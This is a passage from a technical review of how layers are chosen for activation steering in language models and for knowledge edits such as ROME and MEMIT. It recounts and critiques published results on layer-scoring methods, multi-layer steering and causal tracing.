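Subtracting the mean from every difference moves all the points together and leaves the tree unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the mean difference, which is the vector the method adds. The gap between the classes still has some influence through the rescaling, where a larger gap shortens the tree. But a layer where the differences cancelled out, leaving a steering vector of zero, could still rank first.

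The motivation for the score also seems to conflict with how it ranks layers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a single vector can represent the examples at a good layer, but widely scattered differences are harder to represent with one vector. They recognise part of this problem and also report the longest line's share of the tree's total length, because one very long line may mean that the examples fall into two groups and the average represents neither. In their simulation, once the classes were far enough apart, tree length could rank a layer with two such groups above a more coherent one.

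### Recounting the wins over LayerNavigator

Nguyen and colleagues tested their score on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using six tasks made up of yes-or-no questions about persona traits such as conscientiousness and self-awareness. They steered one, two or three layers at once and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the persona. The five models and three layer counts give 15 comparisons, each averaged over the six tasks.

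The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 cases, but a recount shows that this result is for a variant that rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree.

| TopoSteer against LayerNavigator | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 7 | 1 | 7 | +0.1 points |
| Unit-length variant | 10 | 1 | 4 | +2.7 points |

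The argument for the method is that consistency measures only the directions of the differences and ignores their lengths. However, the unit-length variant, which did better than LayerNavigator, also ignores length. The score that uses length, as the theory suggests, did no better than LayerNavigator.

Most of the variant's advantage comes from Qwen2.5-3B, where it beat LayerNavigator by 7.5, 13.5 and 13.5 points. In the other four models, the average difference was 0.5 points. For single-layer steering of Qwen2.5-3B, the variant chose layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers (counting from 0), for all six tasks.

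A gain at the last layer may come from correcting the model's bias towards "Yes" or "No", rather than from the model expressing more of the persona. If no later block processes the vector, it pushes the model towards the same answer on nearly every question. The dataset balances the two answers, so this push could raise the average if the model leaned too far towards the other one. Comparing the gains on questions where "Yes" matches the persona with the gains on those where "No" does would show whether this happened.

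The paper also reports what Nguyen and colleagues describe as an upper bound. For each combination of model and task, they picked the best topological score after seeing the test results, from a large set of scores, distance measures and numbers of layers. The score picked this way matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 combinations, by 4.0 points on average. The winner they list is equivalent to the standard tree length in only 6 of the 30.

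### Comparison with a random middle layer

The same experiments tested a random choice from the middle third of the layers, which amounts to the rule "use a middle layer" without any calculation. This table compares each selector with that random choice over the same 15 averages.

| Selector | Better than random | Within 2 points of random | Average difference | Average without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
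| Discriminability alone | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| LayerNavigator | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| TopoSteer, standard | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| TopoSteer, unit-length | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 | +4.0 | +1.6 |

LayerNavigator and TopoSteer are probably a little better than choosing layers at random, but on most models the gain is only a point or two. Apart from Qwen2.5-3B, the largest exception is the 3-billion-parameter Llama, where both methods beat random selection by 6.0 points when steering two layers. Each random result comes from a single draw of layers per task, so another draw could easily move an average by a point.

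Six of the 15 comparisons provide almost no evidence about which selector is better. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, no selector changed the average by more than 1.3 points from the unsteered model. When steering has so little effect, the choice of layer can't matter much, and the winner of a comparison decided by 0.2 points is nearly random.

A selector can also choose a layer where steering is worse than not steering. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering at LayerNavigator's first choice lowered the probability of the matching answer from 69% to 61%, while steering at the random layer gave 70%.

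The poor result for discriminability alone is surprising, because $d'$ ranks layers in essentially the same way and did well in the studies that tested it. Both results could be right. *Sweep Less, Steer More* compared the chosen layers with the best layer, and a layer can recover most of the best layer's gain without beating a random layer from the middle of the model. The studies also used different models and possibly different steering strengths. Nguyen and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 at every layer, so their results partly reflect which layers suit that value.

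### Rewording the examples

If a score measures a real property of the model, it should choose about the same layer when the examples are reworded without changing their meaning. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this for LayerNavigator on five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using the same six persona tasks. (Thai Le, one of the two, also worked on TopoSteer.) Three programs reworded the examples by swapping in synonyms, altering characters or replacing words with another language model's suggestions. Le and Le then rebuilt the steering vectors and ran LayerNavigator again.

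They report that its chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions, but their table of average shifts contains two values of 20. Both come from vectors built with principal component analysis, which uses the direction in which activations vary most. For the ordinary mean difference, the average shifts in the table's three models ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 layers.

The programs searched for rewordings that made steering fail, and stopped only when the probability of the target answer fell below 0.3 or they ran out of options. Examples written by different people would probably change the choice of layer less.

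The study also contains some of the best evidence for LayerNavigator. Le and Le found the best layer in each case by steering at every layer. With the original wording and the mean difference, LayerNavigator's choice was within two layers of the best in eight of the nine cases in the main table, and 23 layers away in the ninth.

In those nine cases, rewording increased the average distance between LayerNavigator's choice and the best layer from 3.6 to 8.1 layers, but an unstable choice was not the only reason. For religion in Qwen3-14B, the choice moved by only 0.7 layers on average, while its distance from the best layer grew from 1 to 8.7, so the best layer must have moved by about seven layers or more. Missing a shift that large is a worse fault in a predictor than slight instability. But steering on the reworded questions may have worked so poorly at every layer that the "best" layer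 was mostly noise.

If the steering curve is broad, the layer chosen by the score can be within two layers of the best and still beat a random middle layer by only about a point, because a random middle layer is also roughly right.

### Whether any of the scores is principled

A principled score would follow from an account of what steering does to a model. $A_{\text{lin}}$ comes closest, because the argument for it starts from how adding a vector changes the token scores. The argument leaves out the blocks between the steered layer and the output, so it should work best near the end of the model, where the study found most of its successes. However, $A_{\text{lin}}$ predicts the steering effect better than the quantity the argument uses directly, which is the score that the output step gives the target word when applied to the steering vector. Across concepts, the correlation with the steering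 effect was 0.86 to 0.90 for $A_{\text{lin}}$ and 0.73 to 0.84 for that score.

Discriminability and $d'$ come from a theory of classification. Consistency and prompt-boundary alignment measure how well one average vector represents many examples. This is worth checking before steering, but it doesn't show how the model will respond.

The success of opposite measures is another reason to regard these scores as correlates. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is

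$$\|\hat\delta_i - \hat\delta_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\delta_i, \delta_j),$$

so the unit-length version of TopoSteer prefers layers where even the nearest differences point in different directions. Prompt-boundary alignment prefers layers where the differences point the same way. Each beat its comparison in its own experiments, but the two can't both describe what generally makes a layer good for steering.

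The format of the data may explain the conflict. In the persona questions, half the differences run from "No" to "Yes" and half from "Yes" to "No". These shifts cancel in the mean, but they split the differences into two clusters, which lowers the cosines between differences. Low cosines therefore partly reflect the way the questions are written. Prompts for open-ended replies don't have this split.

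A score derived from steering would have to estimate how the behaviour changes when someone adds the vector. For a small push, that is the gradient of the behaviour's probability at layer $\ell$ multiplied by the steering vector there,

$$\Delta p \approx a\,\nabla_{h^{(\ell)}} p \cdot v_\ell,$$

and one backward pass per example gives the gradient at every layer. Some methods for choosing where to edit weights already use gradients. For steering, the estimate could fail at the strengths people normally use, where the response is no longer proportional to the push, so it would need the same tests against random middle layers as the other scores.

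For multiple-choice tasks, skipping the sweep saves very little time. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a method that first steers at every layer on 200 labelled prompts per task, then learns to choose a layer for each input. It took an average of 15.9 minutes per model for all six tasks, compared with 8.4 minutes for TopoSteer, and its results were 2.4 points better. Avoiding the sweep matters much more when each test requires generating replies and paying for a judge. In that case, the evidence supports using alignment or $d'$ to make a shortlist of layers, always including a few middle ones, and then steering at each layer on the shortlist.

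## Steering several layers, or a different layer for each input

The methods described so far add one vector at one layer, the same one for every input. Some researchers steer several layers at once, because the effect of steering at a single layer may fade before it reaches the output. Others choose the layer separately for each input, because a layer that works for one question may fail on another. Both changes have improved results, but part of the improvement comes from stronger steering or from predicting which answer the model should give.

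### Why a single push can fade

*Stories in Space* steered Llama-3.1-8B to change how it rated short stories for emotions such as happiness. The effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair by later layers. Adding probe weights at each of layers 7 to 14 produced a shift that lasted to the output.

Steady repair, in which each block removes the same fraction of the added vector, can't fully explain these results. If each block removed half, only 3% would remain after five blocks, which fits how the single push faded. But the last of the eight pushes, at layer 14, had 18 blocks left to pass through and would have shrunk to about four millionths of its size. Either a push at layer 14 fades more slowly than one a few layers earlier, or the eight pushes together changed something that later layers carried forward. Steering at layer 14 alone,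 and at layer 9 with eight times the strength, would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the fading may also come from the measurement. Each layer's probe has its own direction, so if these directions change with depth, later probes will measure less of a vector even if it stays the same.

In the same study, steering with the mean difference worked at a single layer. So when the effect of steering along probe weights fades, changing the vector is a simpler first step than steering at more layers.

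### How pushes compound

Researchers usually compute each layer's steering vector from the unsteered model's activations, but steering at layer 10 changes the activations at layer 11. Suppose the mean difference between true-answer and false-answer activations is the same vector $v$ at layers 10, 11 and 12. Adding $v$ at layer 10 already moves the average false-answer activation to the true-answer average, so adding it again at layers 11 and 12 overshoots by $2v$.

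One solution is to compute the vectors in order. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a method, Mean-AcT, that steers one layer before estimating the vector for the next. In the example, the gap at layer 11 would then be zero, so the method would add nothing there. The TopoSteer study also tested a version that recomputes the vectors and layer scores after steering each layer, which takes one extra pass over the examples per added layer.

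Real vectors overlap less than in the example, but still a lot. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, on yes-or-no questions about six persona traits. In the middle layers, where steering worked best, the vectors had an average cosine of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. If $K$ vectors have the same length and an average cosine of $\rho$, and later blocks pass them on unchanged, their sum is

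$$\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\rho}$$

times as long as one of them. Three vectors with a cosine of 0.65 give a push 2.6 times as long. Dividing each by $\sqrt{3}$, a common correction, still leaves it 1.5 times as long.

Steering at more layers can make the result worse, even when each layer works well alone. On questions about phenomenal consciousness, steering Llama at the best single layer raised the average probability of the answer that matched the trait from 81.7% to 89.2%. Adding the layer with the next-largest individual effect lowered it to 88.7%, and adding a third lowered it to 73.6%, which is worse than not steering.

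Too much steering also damages the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured this by perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Steering Llama at full strength in the four individually best layers lowered the probability of the matching answer by 4.0 points on average and raised perplexity by 143. At half strength in each layer, the probability rose by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3. The damage varied greatly between traits, though, and 97% of the severe failures in the study came from a single trait in Llama.

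### The number of combinations

A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers to test, 4,960 triples and 201,376 sets of five. An 80-layer model has 82,160 triples. Each set also needs testing at several steering strengths, and the strength could differ from layer to layer.

Testing layers individually and combining the best ones avoids most of the work of testing every combination. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested every triple of layers on every question. On average over each test set, the three layers with the largest individual effects on a question came within about 2.6 points of the best triple for that question. When one fixed triple had to be used for all questions, the same method found the best triple in only 10 of 24 cases. At full steering strength, its choice was about two points worse than the best triple on average, among questions where steering had room to help.

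For the same kind of questions, a third of the best triples of layers in Llama and 61% in Aya contained a layer that did nothing, so two layers would have been enough for those triples.

### Ranges, thresholds and all layers

Steering several layers is an old practice in representation engineering. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), researchers take the differences between paired activations at each layer and keep the direction along which these differences vary most, which gives one direction per layer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) lists *Representation Engineering* (2023) among the studies that steered several or all layers successfully. A direction for every layer makes it easy to steer a whole range of layers but doesn't show which range to use.

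A threshold can set the range of layers automatically. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) use each layer's mean difference as a classifier and steer at every layer where its F1 score is above 0.7. This is a low threshold, because with equal classes, a classifier that labels every example positive has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If 80% of the examples are positive, the same classifier scores 0.89. Vogels and colleagues also compute F1 on the examples that produced the vector, which inflates the score.

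In all six models tested, their method corrected more answers on average than ordinary steering at fixed strengths. But it also adjusts the strength for each token to keep the activation close to those seen with the target behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layer rule contributed. In Gemma-2-2B, raising the F1 threshold above about 0.8 made steering less effective, probably because too few layers were left to steer.

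Steering every layer removes the need to choose a layer, but the results depend on the model. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) trained small weight changes that made models use analogies, bullet points or archaic language, then turned these changes into steering vectors. They measured how often replies showed the requested style.

| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
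| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% |

Most of Mistral's loss came from analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. The all-layer vectors came from separately trained weight changes, so the number of layers was not the only difference. Kunda and colleagues compared their method with older ones at a single layer because, they say, the older methods degrade the text when applied at too many layers.

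Steering one layer more strongly can sometimes work about as well as steering many. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used steered models to write training examples for a detector of unfaithful answers. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.697 with all-layer steering and 0.692 with one-layer steering. The best strength was 0.7 per layer when steering all layers and 9.0 when steering only layer 6. At a strength of 0.7, one-layer steering would probably have looked much worse. But tuning the strength doesn't always remove the difference. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that a method that both rescales and shifts activations worked better when applied to all layers of Gemma-2-2B than to layer 20 alone, even with the strength tuned for each.

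### A layer for each input

*Where to Steer* tests whether the best layer depends on the question. The study used 13 datasets of 1,000 two-choice questions, covering persona traits and risky behaviours, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, the researchers steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded

$$m = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other one. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits $m$ against the strength. A steerability of 1 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 2.7.

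They first tested every layer on each question and picked the best in hindsight. Steering at that layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer for each behaviour. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

These figures are upper limits. We shouldn't expect a practical method to reach them, because finding the best layer this way requires knowing the right answer to each question. Picking the highest of 32 or 40 values also inflates the figures, since some values are high by chance. The fixed layer was a good choice for most purposes, because only each question's three best layers beat it on average.

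The practical method uses an embedding model to turn the prompt into a vector, and a small neural network trained to predict the best layer from that vector. Each behaviour had its own predictor, trained on 400 questions and tested on 500 others. The test prompts also had an added sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. The table gives the average steerability with the mean difference as the steering vector.

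| Test prompts | Llama, fixed layer | Llama, predicted layer | Qwen, fixed layer | Qwen, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same form as in training | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| System message encourages | 1.42 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| System message discourages | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| User message encourages | 1.14 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| User message discourages | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

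On prompts like those in training, the predictor improved steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, far less than the hindsight figures. On the altered prompts, the gains ranged from 12% to 47%. The altered prompts still contain the same kind of question about the same behaviour, so these results don't show whether a predictor would work for a new behaviour.

Predicting the best layer for each input can seem to help more when the fixed layer used for comparison is a poor choice. In Qwen3-32B, it raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99, but steering at the fixed layer had moved only 52% of questions in the right direction. With a steering method that learns a separate vector for each input, the gain in the same model was only 12%.

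The study also covers truthfulness and safety in longer answers, but it measures them by the probability of prewritten answers. A language model judge rated the models' own text for fluency, repetition and coherence, but not for truthfulness or safety. For truthfulness, the table reports the same fixed-layer average and error margin for Llama and Qwen, which may be a copying error.

Steering at the predictor's top two layers instead of one raised steerability on the two-choice questions by 16% in Llama and 25% in Qwen. This is weak evidence that a second layer helps, because steerability measures the effect per unit of strength and the model now received two pushes per unit. Doubling the push at one layer might have done as well or better. With the separately learned vectors, adding a second layer cut steerability roughly in half.

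### Does predicting the answer explain the gain?

Nelwan and Wicaksono developed a method that chooses both the layers and how many to use. It has three parts:

- **A ranker** scores all 32 layers from an embedding of the prompt. Its training data are the effects of steering each layer separately on 200 questions.
- **An answer classifier** uses the same embedding to predict whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait.
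- **A gate** tries the top layer, then the top two, and so on. It keeps the number of layers that most increases the probability of the predicted answer, and stops early when the gain levels off or the model starts to abandon yes-or-no answers.

The answer matters because a fixed set of layers can favour one word. In Llama, the layers that worked best individually helped on questions where "Yes" matched the trait but tended to hurt on those where "No" matched it. A ranker could therefore do well by recognising the right answer and picking layers that favour it, without learning anything else about the question.

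To test this, Nelwan and Wicaksono chose two fixed triples of layers, one for each predicted answer. The table shows the average gain in the probability of the matching answer when three layers were steered at full strength. It includes only questions where the unsteered probability was below 99%.

| How the three layers are chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for all questions | 20.1 points | 0.6 points |
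| Best fixed triple on training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed triples, chosen by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Ranker, separate layers for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best triple for each question, in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Using two triples instead of one added about five points in each model. Ranking the layers separately for each question added almost nothing more in Llama and did worse in Aya. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting the answer.

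Finding the two triples took 155 times as many steered passes as collecting the ranker's training data, because Nelwan and Wicaksono tested all 4,960 triples on 200 questions. When they chose the triples from single-layer effects, using only as much computation as the ranker, the two triples still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama. The ranker is therefore useful in some models when computation is limited.

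In another control, they gave each question the best layers of a different question with the same answer. The question's own layers did better in all 12 tests. They present this as evidence that the best layers depend on more than the answer. But the question's own layers were the best for it of all 4,960 sets of three layers, so another question's layers could at most have tied.

The answer classifier was wrong in only 3.4% of tests, so reporting its prediction would answer most of these questions correctly without steering. Open-ended requests have no "Yes" or "No" to predict, so the method's main source of gain may not carry over to them. *Where to Steer* also used questions with two fixed answers and did not include this control, so its predictor may have benefited in the same way.

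The gate used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and kept nearly all the gain of always using three. It improved fluency mainly for the one trait that had produced most of the severe failures. Steering only the ranker's first choice of layer gave a little over half of the three-layer gain in both models. But single-layer steering always used a strength of 1, so the study doesn't show whether steering one layer more strongly would have matched steering three.

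### When to go beyond one layer

Steering a second or third layer is worth testing when the best single layer causes unacceptable side effects before it changes the behaviour enough. A fair test divides the single layer's steering strength among the chosen layers, then adjusts the total until the side effects match those of the single layer. If steering several layers works no better, the extra layers only add complexity. If it works better and needs full strength at each layer, the researcher should recompute each vector with the earlier layers already steered. Steering every layer needs a separate test in each model, including a check of the generated text.

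The sweep that chose the fixed layer already contains most of the data needed for input-dependent layers. Researchers can look at steering's effect on each example as well as the average. If steering rarely backfires, there is little reason to add a predictor. If it backfires on an easily recognised group, such as questions whose desired answer is "No", researchers can give that group its own layer or leave it unsteered. A ranker is worth adding only if it beats this simple rule on new inputs.

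Running the ranker, classifier and gate adds little time. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's Llama model, these steps added 76 milliseconds per prompt and 2.3% to the total time for a 200-token reply, compared with a fixed set of layers. Collecting the training labels is a bigger obstacle, especially for written replies, because someone must score the results of steering at every layer on hundreds of examples. For written replies, one well-tested layer is the better default until a study shows that predicted layers improve their behaviour.

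## Choosing a layer for a knowledge edit

A knowledge edit stays in the weights and can affect any later text, whereas a steering vector stops acting when the researcher removes it. The researcher needs a layer where an edit can add the new fact without disrupting others. The best-known editing methods use layers chosen by causal tracing, a search for the layers where a model recalls a fact. But tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for editing a particular fact. For most sets of facts, using one fixed layer found by trial edits works almost as well as choosing a layer for each fact.

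### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats a feed-forward network as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector $k$ that the network's last matrix $W$ multiplies, and the value is the product $v = Wk$, which the network adds to the residual stream. On this view, the key at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" identifies the subject, and the value carries properties such as being in Paris.

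Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes one new pair into one layer. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts followed by "Eiffel Tower", and average the keys at the last token of the name. Call the result $k_*$.
2. **Find the value.** With the weights fixed, search by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ at that token that makes the model answer "Rome". A second term in the search keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were.
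3. **Change the matrix** so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

The third step has an exact solution. Let $C$ be the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that make $k_*$ produce $v_*$, the one that disturbs the existing pairs least is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

This matrix has rank one, which means that it adds a multiple of the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, whatever the text. For another key $k$, the multiple is

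$$s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction $s$ of the change that a key receives equals 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key and should be close to 0 for all others. Suppose keys have two coordinates, the first is large for every landmark, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The Eiffel Tower's key is $(3, 2)$ and the Louvre's is $(3, 0)$. Then $s = 1/5$ for the Louvre, so it receives 20% of the change. Without $C$, it would receive $9/13$, or 69%, because the two keys share their largest coordinate. Each layer has its own keys, so two subjects that overlap heavily at one layer may overlap less at another.

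### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of $R$ are the changes they need, the update to one layer is

$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

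where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly to protect old facts. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT minimises squared error over old and new facts together. For a single fact with the same key and required change, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. If $q = 3$, the key gets 75% of the change it needs.

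MEMIT also divides the work among layers. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8, counting from 0. It first finds the activation $z$ that the last of these layers should produce, then edits the layers in order. At layer $\ell$, the required change is

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - \ell + 1},$$

with $L = 8$ and $h^{(L)}$ measured again after each edit. Layer 3 therefore takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 takes a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 takes all that remains. Meng and colleagues spread the change because smaller changes to the weights tend to do less damage. When they compared five sets of layers, larger sets gave better results on every main score, and a set of late layers did considerably worse than the rest.

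### Scoring an edit

CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 false facts with prompts for the three basic checks: the new answer, rewordings and similar subjects. Its basic score is the percentage of prompts for which the desired answer is more probable than the alternative. By that measure, ROME succeeded on 99.9% of edits and 99.1% of rewordings in GPT-J. The true answer remained more probable for 78.9% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 83.0% before editing.

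Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use scores that also reflect the size of the change. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}.$$

The rewrite score uses the edited prompt, and the neighbourhood score uses a prompt about a similar subject. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90 for the Eiffel Tower and from 0.01 to 0.20 for the Louvre. The rewrite score is $0.88/0.98 = 0.90$, and the neighbourhood score is $1 - 0.19/0.99 = 0.81$. CounterFact's basic score would not penalize the change for the Louvre as long as "Paris" stayed more probable than "Rome".

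A fourth check, often called portability, tests whether the model gets the consequences of the edit right, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is now in. A fifth tests for repetitive text. Hase and colleagues also tested whether the subject keeps its other properties, by measuring how much probability the edited model assigns to the original model's descriptions of it. Later layers generally did better on that test, but the other scores mostly got worse at later layers.

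### Causal tracing on the Space Needle

Causal tracing needs three kinds of run. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. **Clean run.** The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens cuts the probability to 0.001.
3. **Restored runs.** The noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer, lets the later layers run as usual, and reads the probability of "Seattle" again.

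The third step repeats for every token and layer. This prompt has nine tokens, so a 28-layer model needs 252 restored runs for each sample of noise. The result at each place is usually a fraction of the lost probability:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If restoring one place brought "Seattle" back up to 0.60, for example, the effect there would be $0.599/0.922$, or 65%. To get one value per layer, Hase and colleagues take the highest effect across tokens.

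Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject raised the corrupted average most around layer 15, to 15.0%. (That is a gain of 6.5 points, but elsewhere the paper gives the gain at that layer as 8.7 points.) The effect of restoring activations had a second peak in the last layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

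Tracing locates individual feed-forward networks less precisely. Restoring the output of one network had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers' networks together. A peak at layer 17 in their results therefore covers layers 13 to 22. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time.

Meng and colleagues then made ROME edits at every combination of layer and token position. The edits generalised best at the subject's last token and at layer 18, within the region that tracing had identified. This agreement between averages became the main argument for choosing the edit layer by tracing.

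### Tracing does not pick the layer for a fact

If editing works best where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than one with a weak effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. Tracing put many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They edited each fact separately at nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. (They count from 1, so their layer 6 is the layer 5 that ROME uses by default in GPT-J.)

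At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger effects were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing added only 0.2 points even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues analyzed these facts separately to address the objection that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits some of the layers storing them. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a different method of locating facts by setting activations to zero.

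### Five editing problems

Tracing may be unsuited to edits that replace a fact. Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, some closer to what tracing does, with four methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and shows the most that tracing added with any method.

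| Problem | Goal of the edit | Extra variance explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

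Tracing partly succeeded only in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. With ROME, it added only 0.3. Fact forcing copies the tracing experiment, including the noise, and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, an editor would have done better by always using the same early-to-middle layer than by following the tracing results.

The small gain for erasure matters more in practice. Knowing a fact's location helped little in removing it from GPT-J, although someone might reasonably expect it to help.

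### How much of the 94.7% comes from the last layer

The choice of layer usually matters less than the 94.7% figure suggests. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so an editor could have picked any of the other eight with almost no loss in this score.

The paper's error figures show how much the last layer contributes. The typical error of predictions based on the layer was 0.073. If that error corresponds to the unexplained 5.3% of the variance, the total variance was $0.073^2/0.053$, or about 0.10, of which the layer explained 0.095. Eight averages between 0.96 and 1 can differ enough to supply at most 0.0004. Nearly all the rest must come from the gap $d$ between the last layer and the others. With equal numbers of edits at the nine layers,

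$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\,d^2 \approx 0.095,$$

which gives a gap of about 0.98. ROME must have failed almost completely at layer 28, and the 94.7% mostly reflects that failure.

The ceiling also weakens the evidence against tracing. When nearly every edit at layer 6 scores about 99%, there is little variation left for anything to predict. Scores on reworded and neighbouring prompts are a fairer test. These are the results for replacing a fact with ROME:

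| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The layer matters moderately for rewording and hardly at all for neighbours. Tracing adds 2.4 points for rewording, but the combined calculation fits a separate slope at each layer, so the gain doesn't show that stronger tracing effects went with better edits. The case against tracing therefore holds despite the ceiling, but the claim that the layer explains nearly everything applies only to the rewrite score. The comparison between layers may also slightly favour layer 6, because Hase and colleagues tuned the editing methods there.

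### Many layers could store a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a large enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute before or after it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured in the ROME paper that any middle feed-forward layer could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues note, however, that swapping a model's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They leave their explanation as a hypothesis.

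On this account, tracing shows where the model carries a fact while it processes the prompt, but an editor needs to know where a new vector will change the answer, which depends on the later layers. Probing and steering differ in much the same way. Tracing was still useful for choosing the token, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject, where the traces were strongest.

Later work mostly supports this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) cites Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis, which found the same pattern in more models. It also cites a 2025 study of small synthetic models in which tracing scores did not predict how badly an edit distorted the model's representations.

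### One fixed layer for all facts

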